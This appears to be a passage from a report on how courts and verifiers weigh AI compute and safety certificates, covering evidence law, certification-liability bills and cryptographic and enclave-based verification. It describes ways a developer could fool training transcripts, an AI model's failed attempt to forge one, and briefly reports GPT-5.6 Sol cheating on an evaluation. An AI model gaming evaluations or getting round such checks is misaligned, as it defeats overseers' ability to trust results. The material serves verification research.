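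The Supreme Court agreed that the statement was inadmissible. It distinguished the books that a railway needs to run trains, such as payrolls and bills of lading, from accident reports whose "primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading". A company couldn't turn its version of events into a business record just by collecting such statements regularly.

Job logs and chip-hour bills resemble the payroll. Engineers need them to run the cluster, and cloud providers need them to charge customers, so an error would cause trouble well before any lawsuit. A memo that an officer commissions after a regulator's letter arrives is closer to the train engineer's statement.

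Routine certificates fall between the two. In *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), the Second Circuit admitted a railway's accident reports because the employees who wrote them had no part in the accident, and because the railway had other uses for the reports, including meeting its duty to report to federal authorities. A legally required yearly compute certificate might be admitted on the same reasoning. But the people who sign it would usually have a stake in the figure, unlike the employees who wrote the railway's reports.

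### When an expert relies on others

Expert witnesses are the main exception to the personal-knowledge rule. Rule 703 lets an expert base an opinion on facts that other people supply, and those facts need not be admissible if experts in the field would reasonably rely on facts of that kind. A doctor can use a nurse's notes and an X-ray report, and an expert in chip performance could similarly use utilisation figures that a cloud provider collected.

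The judge must still find it more likely than not that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, a standard Rule 702 has stated expressly since December 2023. If the underlying facts are inadmissible, the party that called the expert may tell the jury about them only if their value in helping the jury evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs any prejudice. This limit is meant to stop a party from using an expert to tell the jury a fact that the party couldn't prove directly.

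An expert may not simply repeat someone else's opinion either. In *Dura Automotive Systems v. CTS* (2002), a hydrologist testified about polluted wells on the basis of computer models that colleagues had built, but admitted that he was no expert in those models. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of the evidence. It accepted that experts may use assistants to gather data, but these assistants had made professional judgements that the hydrologist couldn't assess.

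A lead auditor who signs for a team of chip specialists could face the same objection, which the company could answer by having the specialists testify too. If the auditor relied instead on the developer's officer, there may be no specialist to call. The opposing lawyer could also point out that auditing standards forbid auditors to base an opinion on management's written representations alone, which is good evidence of what experts reasonably rely on.

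### Laboratory certificates in criminal trials

Three Supreme Court cases about laboratory reports look like close parallels to threshold certificates, but they do not govern civil lawsuits or regulatory proceedings. They rest on the Sixth Amendment, which gives the accused in a criminal prosecution the right to confront the witnesses against them.

In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors proved that a substance was cocaine by submitting sworn certificates from a state laboratory, without calling any analyst to testify. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the certificates were testimony, so the defendant was entitled to question the analysts. The majority argued that questioning can expose an incompetent analyst as well as a dishonest one. The dissenters feared that the rule would take analysts away from their laboratories and let guilty defendants go free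 when an analyst couldn't attend.

The majority cited *Palmer* to explain why the business-records exception didn't apply, since the laboratory had produced the certificates for use at trial. It also said that a clerk who keeps records may certify that a copy of an existing record is genuine, but may not create a new record as evidence against a defendant or interpret what the existing one shows.

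*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) concerned a blood-alcohol report whose author was on unpaid leave. The prosecution called another analyst, who knew the laboratory's procedures but had neither performed nor observed the test. The Court held that this analyst's testimony was not enough, because questions about general procedure couldn't reveal what the first analyst had done.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a substitute analyst gave what prosecutors called an independent opinion, based on an absent analyst's notes. The Court reasoned that the notes supported the opinion only if they were true, so the prosecution had in effect used them as proof. It sent the case back to the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes counted as testimony.

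If prosecutors charged an officer with signing a false compute certificate, these cases could let the officer insist on questioning the person who analysed the logs for the prosecution. A records custodian's certification would be harder to challenge. Federal appeals courts have generally rejected demands to cross-examine the custodian when the certification only confirms that the records are genuine. Defendants still make this objection, as the defence did in *United States v. Harris* in October 2025 over certified business records.

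*Smith* does not apply directly in a civil case, but its reasoning can still help a judge decide how much weight to give the certificate. If an auditor's opinion relies on an officer's figure, that figure supports the opinion only if it is correct.

### Affidavits that nobody read

Home foreclosures by banks were the largest recent test of what happens when people swear to records they haven't checked. In about half of American states, a lender usually has to go to court to foreclose. It can often win without a trial by filing an affidavit from an employee who swears, from personal knowledge of the records, that the borrower owes the money.

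In 2010 the public learned how some employees produced these affidavits. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. A full-time employee doing nothing else would have about a minute for each. He checked the figures against a computer screen but didn't read the rest or inspect the exhibits, and he signed without a notary present, although the documents stated otherwise. The press called this robo-signing.

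One of his affidavits had helped win a judgement against Nicolle Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine. After he testified, the trial judge set the judgement aside, found that the affidavit had been made in bad faith and ordered the lender's side to pay some of Bradbury's legal costs. In 2011 Maine's highest court called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice", but it upheld the judge's refusal to hold anyone in contempt, and the lender could try again with proper evidence.

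Several large banks suspended foreclosures while they reviewed their paperwork. In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states, mostly as relief for borrowers. The settlement covered other abuses as well as false affidavits. The servicers agreed that signers would review reliable evidence before signing, and that staff would re-check a statistically valid sample of affidavits every quarter. Criminal punishment was rare, but Lorraine Brown, who ran a document company called DocX, received five years in prison for a scheme in which staff forged signatures on more than a million documents.

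Most of the unread affidavits were probably right about the main point. Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files and reported that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. But they found a few sales that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was in a programme to reduce the payments. An employee might have noticed these problems by reading the file, but not while signing a document every minute.

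### Rules that fix the weight in advance

A contract or a law can set in advance how much a certificate counts as evidence. Under a conclusive-evidence clause, the parties agree to treat a certificate as final. In *Kihlberg v. United States* (1878), the army paid a haulier by distance, and the contract left an army quartermaster to fix the distances. The haulier complained that they were too short. The Supreme Court held that the quartermaster's figures bound both parties unless there was fraud, or a mistake so gross that it implied bad faith.

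The UK Supreme Court considered a similar clause in *Sara & Hossein Asset Holdings v. Blacks Outdoor Retail* (2023). A shop's landlord certified service charges of about £400,000, and the lease made the certificate conclusive unless it contained an obvious error or was fraudulent. The court made the tenant pay first, which protected the landlord's cash flow, but the certificate did not stop the tenant from arguing afterwards that it had never owed the money.

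Such clauses save time, and two companies may sensibly agree that a cloud provider's meter will settle how many chip-hours a customer must pay for. But such an agreement doesn't make the meter more accurate, and it binds only the parties, so a regulator or an injured member of the public could still dispute the reading.

EU product law uses a weaker device, the presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system or general-purpose model that follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only if the system or model actually follows the standard, and an authority can rebut it. The Act's compute threshold works similarly, since a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may still argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

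Everyone may end up relying on a certifier who hasn't looked at the records. The French company PIP made breast implants from industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. TÜV made several announced visits but didn't inspect the company's purchase records. A patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued and argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to examine business records, test the products or make surprise visits, although it had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The EU's newer medical-device rules require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

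A court can also presume facts against a company that withholds evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a court orders a company to disclose relevant evidence and the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A developer ordered to disclose the test results behind a certificate could not protect itself by producing only the certificate.

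### Should certification protect a developer from lawsuits?

California considered a much larger reward for certified developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses an early version of the bill, under which private bodies chosen by the Attorney General would certify AI models. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

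Supporters included academics who argued that technology changes too fast for ordinary agencies and that independent experts could set strong standards and keep them current. Legal protection would give developers a reason to volunteer. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for keeping market incentives, but warned lawmakers to be careful about who decides whether a company is making a good-faith effort.

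The committee staff thought the incentives would work against safety. In their example, a company notices serious safety faults in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, one kills a pedestrian, and the family can't recover damages from anyone involved. A company would do better not to look for faults, since knowing about them might turn negligence into intent. Certifiers who compete for clients would also be tempted to lower their standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts can already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of reasonable care.

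The committee persuaded the bill's author to replace the complete defence with a presumption of due care, which an injured person could rebut with contrary evidence. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption was later dropped too. By July 2026 the bill was about standards for auditors and had a new clause on lawsuits, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and another bill on AI auditors in September. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, and the state has until 2028 to set criteria for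 the auditors.

The clause refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed", rather than to a favourable result. An injured person could therefore rely on it too, perhaps to show that an auditor had warned the developer. The judge or jury decides how much weight to give the audit, and can ask what the auditor saw.

Ohio's House Bill 628 would go much further. According to Maisva's *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (2026), verification by a licensed private body would create a presumption against liability for the risks that the body had checked. To overcome that presumption, an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence of misconduct listed in the bill, such as misleading the verifier, and would have to show that it caused the injury. The listed misconduct does not include simple carelessness in designing the model.

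In an ordinary civil case, the injured person only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Ohio's standard is "clear and convincing" evidence, which lawyers often put at around 75%, though no rule sets a number. Someone whose evidence made it 65% likely that a developer had misled its verifier would prove that point under the ordinary standard but not under Ohio's. The developer would usually hold the records that could raise that probability.

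The Ohio bill provides a check on lax verifiers by requiring the Attorney General to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved causes material harm of the kind the verifier was meant to prevent. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) page lists hearings on 3 and 11 March 2026, but no vote to send the bill out of committee.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they met certain conditions, including having a public safety plan. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) records a referral in February, and experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. The state enacted its audit law instead.

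Legal protection might be justified if certifiers rarely approved false claims and had seen the records. Neither condition has been established for AI, and a presumption would give a careless certificate the same legal force as a careful one. California's final wording is safer because a court can give each audit the weight it deserves. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, which the Assembly committee also describes, would instead start by giving verifiers access. Licensed verifiers would assess large developers twice a year and could see unredacted materials and records.

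### Three certificates before a judge

Suppose a regulator sues the developer in the invented example for failing to publish the reports required above 10^26 FLOP, and the case reaches a federal court. The developer has three certificates.

| Certificate | Developer offers it to prove the run stayed under | Regulator offers it against the developer | Weight if admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A custodian certifies that the attached job logs are genuine | Admissible, with notice and a chance to inspect | Admissible | Strong support for what the logs record, but no total until someone calculates it |
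| An officer who relied on staff certifies "below 10^26" | Probably inadmissible hearsay | Admissible as the company's own statement | Weak proof of the figure, strong proof of what the company claimed |
| An auditor who relied on the officer certifies "in our opinion, below 10^26" | Report probably inadmissible; expert testimony in serious doubt | Admissible if the developer adopted the report as its own | Very little beyond the officer's statement |

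The officer could testify but would soon have to admit that the figure came from a summary. The developer would then need testimony from the engineer who wrote the summary. Under questioning, the engineer would probably explain which jobs went into the total, and that would reveal the mistake.

The auditor would fare worse under questioning, because a lawyer could establish that the auditor had opened none of the logs. The judge might exclude the opinion for lack of sufficient facts, or admit it and let the jury decide how much weight to give it.

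Only the custodian's certificate brings the records into court, and here it would help the regulator. An expert for either side could use the records to add the reinforcement learning jobs that the engineer left out and show that the total was over the limit. The custodian's evidence would then contradict the other two signers, even though the custodian had never calculated a total.

If the developer had deleted the logs, the outcome would depend partly on when and why. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company had a duty to keep them for litigation and destroyed them to deprive the other side of them. A company that deleted its logs under a routine 90-day policy, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, would not face that presumption, but it would also have no records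 to support its officer's figure.

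## Can cryptographic or hardware proof replace sight of the records?

A developer that opens its records to an auditor risks leaking valuable information. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the weights of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and that their security is increasingly a national concern. Computer scientists are therefore looking for ways to let a verifier check claims about a training run or safety test without seeing the weights, data or methods. Their techniques already work on small training runs and on tests of at least one commercial model. These techniques can show that a run happened as the developer declared, but they can't reveal undeclared runs.

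Most of these techniques combine a few tools. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different fingerprint. A commitment is a published fingerprint that fixes hidden data in advance, so the developer can later reveal some of the data and prove it hasn't changed. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else about the data.

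### Keeping a transcript of a training run

Training repeats one step many times, perhaps a million. In each step, a program takes the current weights, a batch of data and the state of the optimiser (the running averages that the training method keeps between steps), and computes new weights and a new state. A training transcript records this in a form that someone can check:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the training program and the starting weights.
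2. At each step, it commits to the batch of data and to the weights and optimiser state before and after the update.
3. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or alter a step without changing every later record.
4. Once a step's record is fixed, a random draw decides whether to replay it. To replay a step, a program runs the declared update again on the same inputs and compares the results.

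The draw has to come last. A developer that knew in advance which steps the program would replay could cheat on all the others.

Suppose the program replays each step with probability p, and a replay always exposes a false step. One false step escapes with probability 1 − p, and k false steps all escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of replaying each step | 1 false step | 10 false steps | 100 false steps | 1,000 false steps |
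|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

With a 1% replay rate, a transcript with 300 false steps would pass about 5% of the time, which is how often the thorough auditor in the worked example signed a false claim.

But k is the number of false entries in the transcript, which doesn't show how much computation was hidden. A developer could pause the declared run, train the model in secret for weeks, and record the whole change as a single step. A verifier that replays 1% of steps would miss this 99% of the time. To check compute, the verifier should also replay any step that took unusually long or changed the weights unusually much.

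### Training Witnesses

Until recently, keeping such a transcript for a large model took too much time and storage. A model with two billion parameters takes about 4 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so saving a copy at each of a million steps would fill 4 petabytes. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found a method that needs much less time and storage. They wanted to help readers of machine-learning papers, who can seldom afford to repeat a training run to find out what data went into it.

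The threat model rightly assumes a malicious trainer who controls the training script, data, memory and storage. The trainer may also collude with the host program that produces the transcript on the same machine, but can't break standard hashes or digital signatures. The verifier holds the starting state, the final weights and a hash of the declared training program.

The system records a sketch of the weights instead of saving them all. It multiplies each table of weights by a fixed random table with far fewer columns, which gives a few weighted sums of each row, and then hashes the result. If there are 20 sums per row, an edit has to change at least 21 of a row's weights to leave its sums unchanged. Smaller edits therefore show up in the sketch, and an edit that doesn't show up changes more weights, so a replay is more likely to find it.

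The system hashes the optimiser state separately. It also hashes every short sequence of training text, so a verifier can later check whether the declared run used a particular passage. This could expose a developer that trained on a safety test's questions.

In the tests, the system replayed 1% of steps. It chooses them by hashing each step's record after the trainer has committed to the result. In a replay, it compares the sketch and the full optimiser state, and checks one randomly chosen weight exactly.

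A replay may still miss a carefully designed edit that leaves both the sketch and the optimiser state unchanged, because it will catch that edit only if the one weight it checks is one that changed. If the edit affects 1% of the weights, the chance of catching each false step is 1 in 10,000, and there is a 99% chance that 100 such steps would all go undetected. Ordinary training on undeclared data is much easier to catch, because it usually changes the sketch and the optimiser state too.

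Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, using one or two GPUs. When they added, removed or replaced training text, the detection rates almost exactly matched the theory. They spread the tampering evenly through the run, so these results don't cover the single large jump. They also searched for changes to a 100-million-parameter model that would alter its behaviour without disturbing the sketch, and the sketch detected every attack they plotted.

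For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. If the same ratio held for the hypothetical 60-day run on 50,000 chips, training would take up to about 11 days longer. Nobody has tested the system at close to that scale. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the verifier rejects any run the trainer aborts. Otherwise, a trainer could keep restarting until the random draw missed its cheating. Large clusters break down every few hours, so a frontier developer would need a way to record restarts honestly.

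The fast version relies on a trusted obfuscated virtual machine, a program with deliberately scrambled code that runs on the trainer's own computer, holds the secret keys and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it. As a small test, they gave an AI model, Kimi K3, eight hours to produce a false transcript that would pass, and it failed. They don't claim that the virtual machine is fully secure, and a frontier developer could spend months on the same problem with stronger models. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the virtual machine, but the overhead figures cover only the fast version.

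### What a transcript would add to a compute certificate

Liu and Sharma designed their system to check training data, but a verifier could also use it to check compute. The transcript covers every batch, so the verifier can count the tokens instead of taking the number on trust, and the final weights show the number of parameters. The verifier can then calculate compute as 6 × parameters × tokens.

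It could also have caught the invented engineer's mistake. Suppose the company had kept a transcript of the main run only. The transcript would be valid and would support a figure of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. But reinforcement learning changed the weights afterwards, so the released model's weights would not match the transcript's last entry. A verifier who insisted on a match would have rejected the transcript, and the company would have had to explain what happened in between.

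The verifier must also check the start of the run. A developer could train a model for a month, call the result its "starting weights" and begin the transcript there. For a model trained from scratch, the developer can publish the random seed that generated the first weights, so the verifier can regenerate them.

A valid transcript still might not establish the legal compute total. It leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, and the European Commission counts some of that compute.

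The verifier needs the starting state and the final weights, so the system suits developers that publish their weights. A developer that keeps its weights secret would need a zero-knowledge proof or protected hardware to let the verifier make the comparison without seeing them.

### Earlier methods, and the price of zero knowledge

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", in which the trainer regularly saves copies of the model and a verifier repeats some of the training between them. Liu and Sharma consider it impractical at scale because it requires moving and storing so many weights. In 2023, Dami Choi and colleagues proposed a check that relies on a language model briefly memorising text it has just trained on, which leaves traces of the order it saw the data in. Their check is fairly fast, but it can't reliably detect extra data that the trainer didn't declare.

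Other researchers tried to prove every step of training cryptographically. *zkDL* (2023) describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training, and handled models of about 10 million parameters. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented another in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), for a model and dataset to which the trainer has committed.

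These proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single fine-tuning step for a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. That figure is for a less demanding kind of fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model. Proving is slow because the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation and uses arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for. If the same ratio held for the invented run, proving every step would occupy all 50,000 chips for about 164 years. Proving a random 1% of the steps would still take 20 months.

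Some newer proofs avoid this overhead by certifying the finished model instead of the training process. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. Xia and colleagues describe a similar one for language models, in which the trainer proves that the model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The work needed for the proof doesn't depend on how many steps the training took. But such a proof is little use for a compute threshold, because a developer could reach the same score with very different amounts of computation.

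Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the data and the weights, but according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), they generally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a different scheme could be practical. The developer would commit to its model architecture, data and starting weights, then publish hashes of its intermediate calculations during training. An auditor would pick steps at random, and the developer would produce proofs only for those. The scheme keeps the architecture secret. It also checks the rounded arithmetic that the chips performed, whereas earlier proofs check a converted version of the calculation.

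Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to give exactly the same results every time. An earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working proof of concept to take about three years, and they list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, so it couldn't verify many current frontier models or the stage of training that the engineer in the invented example left out.

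The design also needs evidence from a source the developer doesn't control, because a developer could otherwise publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The auditor would install a device on the network cables between machines to record hashes of the traffic, and the developer would have to show that the declared training produces the same traffic.

Another proposal, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, also relies on network devices and random samples. Its tentative plan is to repeat the sampled work on computers cut off from any network, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

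### Testing a model that nobody may see

In hardware attestation, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses a key derived from them to sign a list of hashes of the software it has loaded. A verifier can use the manufacturer's published credentials to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

Such a chip provides an enclave, a protected environment whose memory is encrypted so that the machine's owner can't read it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe how a careful user checks an enclave before sending it secrets. The user supplies a fresh random number that the signed message must include, so that nobody can pass off an old message as new. The user then checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software they expect. A match means little unless someone has rebuilt the software from its public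 source code and got the same hashes.

An enclave can run a safety test on a model without revealing its weights to the evaluator. The developer sends the weights to the enclave, the evaluator sends the test questions, and both approve the code before it runs. The enclave releases only the results they agreed on. If it also hashes the weights it loaded and signs that hash together with the score, anyone can later check which model the score belongs to.

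Either party may also want to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues let each side redact parts of its program if those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Early tests had to be small. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran safety benchmarks in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, and notes that GPU enclaves could not yet spread a model over several GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says the company's newer systems support up to eight GPUs, at up to 98% of normal performance.

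In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the Institute's secret questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing time. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on and run a joint test, but it didn't protect any real secrets.

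A test with real secrets followed in August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model. The research institute AVERI tested it with private questions from the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested it with private questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights and Google DeepMind never saw the questions or the answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to making sure that a student can't see an exam in advance.

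The enclave is more reliable than a contract at keeping a company from training a later model on the evaluator's questions, even by accident, because the company never sees them. But it could also make the evaluator's work harder, because in the design that Trask and colleagues describe, the evaluator receives only aggregate results. An evaluator who saw only a score would have missed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, unless the developer had agreed to release the transcripts or let a monitoring program read them inside the enclave.

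Some evaluators also want to look inside the model. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed an enclave in which an auditor could record some of a model's internal activity and steer it without taking the weights away, according to Tinfoil (2026), which provided the platform.

### What a valid proof leaves open

An attested score shows that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test, but not that the test was any good. An enclave could have authenticated every run in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol without making the time horizon estimate any more trustworthy.

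A further difficulty arises when a test needs human judgement, such as biologists deciding whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove, in a standard mathematical model of cryptography, that no zero-knowledge method works for every computation that relies on an outside source, such as a person or a laboratory experiment. Such a method is possible if the source signs each answer. The biologists would therefore have to sign their grades, and the proof would show what grades they gave but not whether the grades were right.

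The model that passed the test may not be the one that customers use. To show that it is, the developer could run its public service in enclaves and let users compare the hash of the weights with the hash in the test result. Microsoft already offers something close to this, a confidential service that, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). All three matter because a change to the instructions or the software can change how the model behaves.

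Exact matching is also strict. If a developer compresses the weights to make the model cheaper to run, the hash changes even if the behaviour hardly does. The developer then has to repeat the test on the compressed version or persuade someone that the difference is harmless.

No transcript or attested test can show that the developer did nothing else. To show that, a verifier has to account for all the chips the developer could have used. Cryptography may help with part of this task by detecting secret training that a developer labels as work for customers. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* identifies a property that answering users' requests naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. It proposes protocols for checking, without revealing confidential information, whether everything running in a data centre has this property, but a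 verifier would still have to know that the data centre exists.

### Who still has to be trusted

Enclaves move much of a verifier's trust from the developer to the chip maker. If the manufacturer leaked its keys or used them to certify a fake chip, the chip's signatures would prove nothing. The lowest layers of software on the chip are secret, so outsiders can't rebuild them and must rely on the manufacturer's account of what they do. Researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips, and Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has stolen the key.

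Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against the user. That is usually a reasonable assumption, but in the Gemini pilot Google owned both the model and the cloud it ran on, so the evaluators were relying on the chip makers not to help Google read their questions. A cloud provider with no stake in the result would have protected them better at little extra cost.

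Two rival governments might not accept this kind of trust, since a handful of companies make the chips. AAL-4, the highest of the proposed assurance levels for AI audits, would need hardware that both sides trust. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that developing and deploying new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring and controlling models in use. He finds that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

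A verifier can check a few facts without the manufacturer's key. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured tiny differences in how long the parts of a GPU take to reach its memory. The pattern revealed the type of chip and served as a fingerprint for the individual chip, although the two chips they compared most closely were different products. They also used network delays to place one rented GPU within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. A verifier could use such measurements to confirm the chip type, and therefore the peak speed used in the hardware formula for compute. The measurements don't show what the chip was computing, and its owner can refuse to run the test.

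Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on a chip maker, but a verifier still has to trust the software that checks them and the people who translated the claim into mathematics. If those people left reinforcement learning out of the definition of the run, as the engineer did, the proof would be valid and the total would still be too low.

Most readers will never check a proof or rebuild an enclave's software. They will read someone else's statement that the check was done, which is another certificate. Its advantage over an auditor's letter is that other people can repeat the check. If a developer has swapped the software in an enclave, one honest person can expose the swap by rebuilding the approved version and publishing the mismatch.
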